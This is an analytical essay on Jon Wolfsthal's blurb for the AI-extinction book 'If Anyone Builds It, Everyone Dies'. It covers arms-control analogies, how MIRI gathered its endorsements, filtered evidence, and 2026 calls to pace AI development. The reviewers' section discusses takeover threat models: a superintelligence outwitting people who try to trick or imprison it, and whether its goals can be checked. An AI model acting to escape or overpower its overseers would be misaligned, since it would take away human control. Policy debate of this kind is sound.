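The roundtable's participants noted, however, that people know fairly well what nuclear weapons would do and mostly disagree about whether anyone will use them. With superintelligence, experts also disagree about whether and how it would kill anyone. Nuclear policy thinking therefore supports Wolfsthal's call for government action better than it supports his "almost certainly". *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns more sharply that equating AI with nuclear attack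 invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

Wolfsthal's experience seems most relevant to competition. In the interview with Harris, he predicts that after New START expires, each side will suspect that it is falling behind and deploy more weapons, the other will do the same in response, and neither will end up better off. He makes a similar prediction about AI companies in the blurb.

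The competitors in the nuclear arms race were states, but in AI they are mostly companies. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because a government can order a company within its borders to stop, while nobody can order a nuclear-armed state to. But the government also knows less about the technology. Washington ran the Manhattan Project and understood what it was building, whereas today it depends on the companies to tell it what their systems can do. The participants put the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, so a government that wanted to stop the work would face far larger commercial interests.

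Wolfsthal told Harris that Washington and Moscow had accepted limits on their arsenals for 53 years, even while they fought proxy wars and aimed missiles at each other. This is decent evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without trust if each can check what the other is doing.

Checking would be harder with AI, partly because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in a background paper for the roundtable that data, training methods and system design matter too.

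Panda also doubts that the world would know when superintelligence had arrived. Everyone learned of the atomic bomb from Hiroshima. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, was less obvious. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about what they meant, and President Truman apparently still had doubts well after that year. An AI breakthrough inside a company's data centre might leave no traces. Countries enforcing a treaty would then have to detect the project before it succeeded, and according to the book they would get no second chance.

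Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up the bomb also got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament. An AI treaty could perhaps let countries use weaker, safer systems in return for not building stronger ones. Panda thinks that satisfying the leading countries, those close behind and everyone else with one bargain will be "a tall task". Countries would also need to know how powerful a system can be before it becomes unsafe, which is much of what the book's critics and defenders disagree about.

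The participants doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the nonproliferation system in one step. They preferred to start with smaller steps, such as agreed terms, shared testing methods and red lines around the most dangerous uses. Arms control also developed gradually, and the first limits on American and Soviet arsenals came more than twenty years after both countries had the bomb. If Wolfsthal accepts the book's argument, he has reason to doubt that there is time to build up AI limits as gradually, but he doesn't explain in his blurb or his comment for FLI how governments could move faster.

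## How was the endorsement received, and how much does it prove?

Wolfsthal's blurb seems to have mattered most to the people who asked him for it. In MIRI's June 2025 announcement, the writer was very surprised by the praise from national security professionals. The writer had assumed that many people found the extinction threat credible but that far fewer would say so publicly, and now suspected that this was "much less true" than it had seemed.

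But the same announcement describes recent conversations with members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff, many of whom declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Wolfsthal's blurb is a poor guide to whether serving officials would endorse the book publicly, because he had left the White House in 2017 and worked for a think tank. He didn't need anyone's vote and probably didn't need an agency's permission.

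### How MIRI found its endorsers

Someone who worked on getting blurbs said in the online discussion of the announcement that MIRI sent copies mainly to people whose endorsement would help the book, and that it often knew little about their opinions on AI. This person would have bet against getting blurbs from Bernanke, Shanahan and Spaulding, but didn't know Wolfsthal well enough to guess.

Soares gave a rough count of the responses a week later, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, while approaches through friends of friends nearly always worked. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Soares thinks MIRI approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave what he calls strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the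 seventh said they had no time, which Soares admits may have been a polite refusal.

Six out of seven is an impressive rate, but Soares uses "strong praise" broadly. He describes only Shanahan's praise as qualified, so he must be counting Spaulding's blurb as strong praise, even though she tells readers they needn't agree with the book's predictions. His tally measures how many people would recommend the book, which they can do without believing it.

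Soares also singled out the national security group after seeing how well it had responded. People who work in AI, who are best placed to judge the technical argument, mostly kept quiet. They may have had reasons unrelated to the argument, since some of their employers are trying to build superintelligence. But someone who reads only the praise page can't tell that MIRI asked people in AI.

By June 2025 Wolfsthal had spent months running an AI project funded by the Future of Life Institute, whose president also endorsed the book. MIRI may not have known what he thought, but he was probably more receptive to the book than most nuclear specialists.

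### Does an endorsement show that the book is right?

One reader of the announcement objected that MIRI was relying on *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence selected because it points one way. The reader compared blurbs with job references. Job applicants also choose people who will praise them, but only from the few who have worked with them and know what they are like. An author can ask hundreds of famous people, most of whom have no special knowledge of the subject, and print only the favourable replies. The reader first thought such blurbs were worthless as evidence unless MIRI had sent the book to sceptics, but later called them very weak evidence.

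The number of people MIRI asked makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of endorsing the book if its argument is right and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong. A reader who initially gives the argument a 20 per cent chance of being right then learns that at least one specialist has endorsed the book. If MIRI asked *n* people, the chance of at least one endorsement is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is 30 per cent if the argument is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong.

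| People asked | Chance of at least one endorsement if the book is right | Chance if it is wrong | Reader's new estimate that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| 7 | 92% | 52% | 31% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% | 20% |

If MIRI had asked fifty people for an endorsement, it would almost certainly have got one even for a bad book, so readers would learn almost nothing about the book's quality from seeing one.

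However, MIRI got six endorsements from seven people. With the same invented rates, that would multiply the odds in the book's favour by more than 500 and leave the reader almost sure of human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence. This absurd result comes from assuming rates that are too low. If they were anywhere near 10 or 30 per cent, six endorsements out of seven would be extremely unlikely whether or not the book was right, so the people MIRI approached must have been much more willing to say yes.

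Suppose instead that 90 per cent of them would endorse the book if it is right, and 80 per cent if it is wrong, because most of them can't check the technical steps and like the call for government action. Six endorsements from seven people then multiply the odds by

(0.9⁶ × 0.1) ÷ (0.8⁶ × 0.2) ≈ 1.01,

and the reader stays at about 20 per cent.

Soares disclosed the number of people asked, but that answers only half of the objection. It doesn't show whether the endorsers can tell a sound argument about neural networks from an unsound one, and there is little reason to think Wolfsthal can do this much better than any other careful reader. His opinion should count for more on the prediction in the long version of his blurb, that companies' incentives to build superintelligence "will win the day" unless governments act together.

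*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds like the title of a crank's book, and several people in the discussion argued that praise from a former White House official or Federal Reserve chairman gives a stranger a reason to open it. This seems right, but the praise is only a reason to read the argument, and it adds almost nothing for someone who already has.

### Does it show that people will now speak openly?

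MIRI's defenders in the discussion mostly cared about a different claim, that respected people had become willing to publicly call extinction by AI a serious danger. At least one readily agreed that the blurbs are very weak evidence that the book is correct, but said that others working on AI safety had tried for years to get such endorsements and failed.

Filtering weakens this second claim much less, because a single endorsement is enough to show that at least one former senior White House official would endorse such a book, however many others refused.

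MIRI also had some evidence of how the endorsements looked from Washington. Soares had been showing them to a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares thought the bill should have been far more explicit about extinction, while the friend thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. The friend now said that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice and still seem respectable. This reaction carries some weight because the friend had disagreed with Soares. The friend still wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have done better, since what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

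It is harder to tell whether opinion had changed, because the book didn't exist in 2021 and we can't know how Wolfsthal would have responded to it then. A commenter whose friend had passed a copy to Bernanke guessed that it would have received much the same blurbs that year, simply because general readers find it persuasive. Hundreds of prominent people in AI had also signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. Wolfsthal may have been early for a nuclear specialist, but the debate he joined was already respectable among computer scientists.

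### How far the blurb travelled

Besides writing a blurb for the book, Wolfsthal was scheduled to discuss it with Soares at the Washington bookshop Politics and Prose on 26 September 2025, ten days after publication, according to the event notice *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) later thanked him on Bluesky for "the great conversation".

That evening is the most likely occasion for him to have explained what he thinks of the argument. AudioAZ's *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists a recording, but there seems to be no published transcript. Taking part shows that he was willing to be associated with the book after it came out, but not that he agreed with all of it, since the partner in a bookshop conversation often puts the audience's doubts to the author.

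Others mostly referred to the endorsements as a group. When Soares appeared on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that September, the host, Jon Bateman, told listeners they might be surprised by the range of prominent figures who thought Soares was "worth listening to". That is a fair description of the blurbs, but a weaker claim than saying those figures think Soares is right.

Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for a March event, lists Stephen Fry and "the former senior director of the White House NSC" as endorsers. The latter could be Wolfsthal, but it could equally be Fiona Hill, who held the same rank and also praised the book. The National Security Council has many senior directors, each with a different subject, and the notice leaves out the endorser's, so readers could easily think that this person had run the whole council.

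Long reviews in Lawfare and The Argument examine the book's argument closely, but neither mentions Wolfsthal. This isn't surprising, because a blurb doesn't help a reviewer check an argument. The book also received much more prominent publicity than his endorsement. According to MIRI, it reached eighth place on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list, and both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* recommended it.

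### What the reviewers made of the argument

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, thinks the book is strongest when it claims that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a modern army fighting one from the 1800s, but Piper prefers to compare it to a parent dealing with a small child. A five-year-old who has spilled the superglue doesn't realise that the glue on their hands reveals it. People who plan to trick or imprison a superintelligence would be in the child's position, unable to guess which of their mistakes were obvious.

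Piper's main complaint is that the book depends on two further premises that it barely defends. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions extremely well but has no long-term goals of its own. People might use such a system to cure cancer without risking a takeover. The other is that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs. Piper replies that researchers understand much more about how AI could be dangerous than they did five years ago. Reading the book did not resolve her uncertainty about whether developers could shape an AI's wants.

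The first of these premises looks stronger than Piper's complaint suggests. She points out herself that companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, because customers want AI to do whole jobs. A superintelligence that only answers questions may be possible, but it isn't what the companies are trying to sell.

In the book and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered Kraus's suggestion that engineers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. They think an AI able to solve the safety problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold. In mathematics, people can often check a proof they could never have found, but nobody has a comparable way to check an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on tests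 of weak systems to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

That comparison works only if a system able to kill everyone differs sharply from the one before it. Clara Collier, whose *More Was Possible* is among the harshest reviews, makes this point in a comment on a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She thinks the case needs "some kind of radical discontinuity", and that without one it may be plausible but isn't certain. Some of the book's defenders answer that it argues only that everyone would die, and never set out to prove that readers should be more than 90 per cent confident of this. This answer helps Yudkowsky and Soares more than Wolfsthal, who says they make a compelling case that extinction would "almost certainly" follow.

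Several reviewers who share the authors' worry were harder on the book than Wolfsthal was. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, calls it "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing. Piper wishes they had hired a better editor, and Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book "such a chore to read" when it should be a wake-up call. Piper and Collier knew the debate well and noticed missing steps that a newcomer might overlook. This supports the objection that MIRI's endorsers were not the best judges of the argument.

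Critics who doubted the argument still worried about superintelligence. Piper concludes that nobody should be building it. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she writes, people wouldn't spend much time on whether the company was exaggerating its progress. The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic of the book, says in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it will be "extremely valuable" to have the option of slowing AI development. Both are close to Wolfsthal on what governments should do, though neither relies on his "almost certainly".

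### Calls to slow down in 2026

Kraus also doubts that society would approach superintelligence as carelessly as it does in the book's story about Sable. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies were openly asking governments to control the pace of AI development.

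In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A year earlier, most of the AI workers MIRI approached had declined to comment on the book. The comparison is rough, because signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is safer than endorsing a book alone, and its proposal is much more modest than the book's. Still, the letter is a clear sign that people in the industry had become more willing to speak.

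Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also called in 2026 for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* under which governments could block risky training and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A wait of two or three months makes sense if developers can use it to find and fix problems, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers cannot do this for a superintelligence.

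Elected officials have also become more open about the book, though it is hard to say how much. In June 2025 Soares complained that no member of Congress who had praised it in private would endorse it in public. By March 2026, according to Harvard Law School, speakers had cited it in both Congress and the House of Lords, though they did not necessarily agree with it.

There is no sign that Wolfsthal's blurb contributed to the employees' letter or to Amodei's proposals. The rapid automation of AI research, which both address directly, is a much more likely cause. The letter and the proposals do fit the warning about companies' incentives in the long version of his blurb. The employees and Amodei turned to governments to set the pace, which suggests they didn't expect competing companies to do so on their own.
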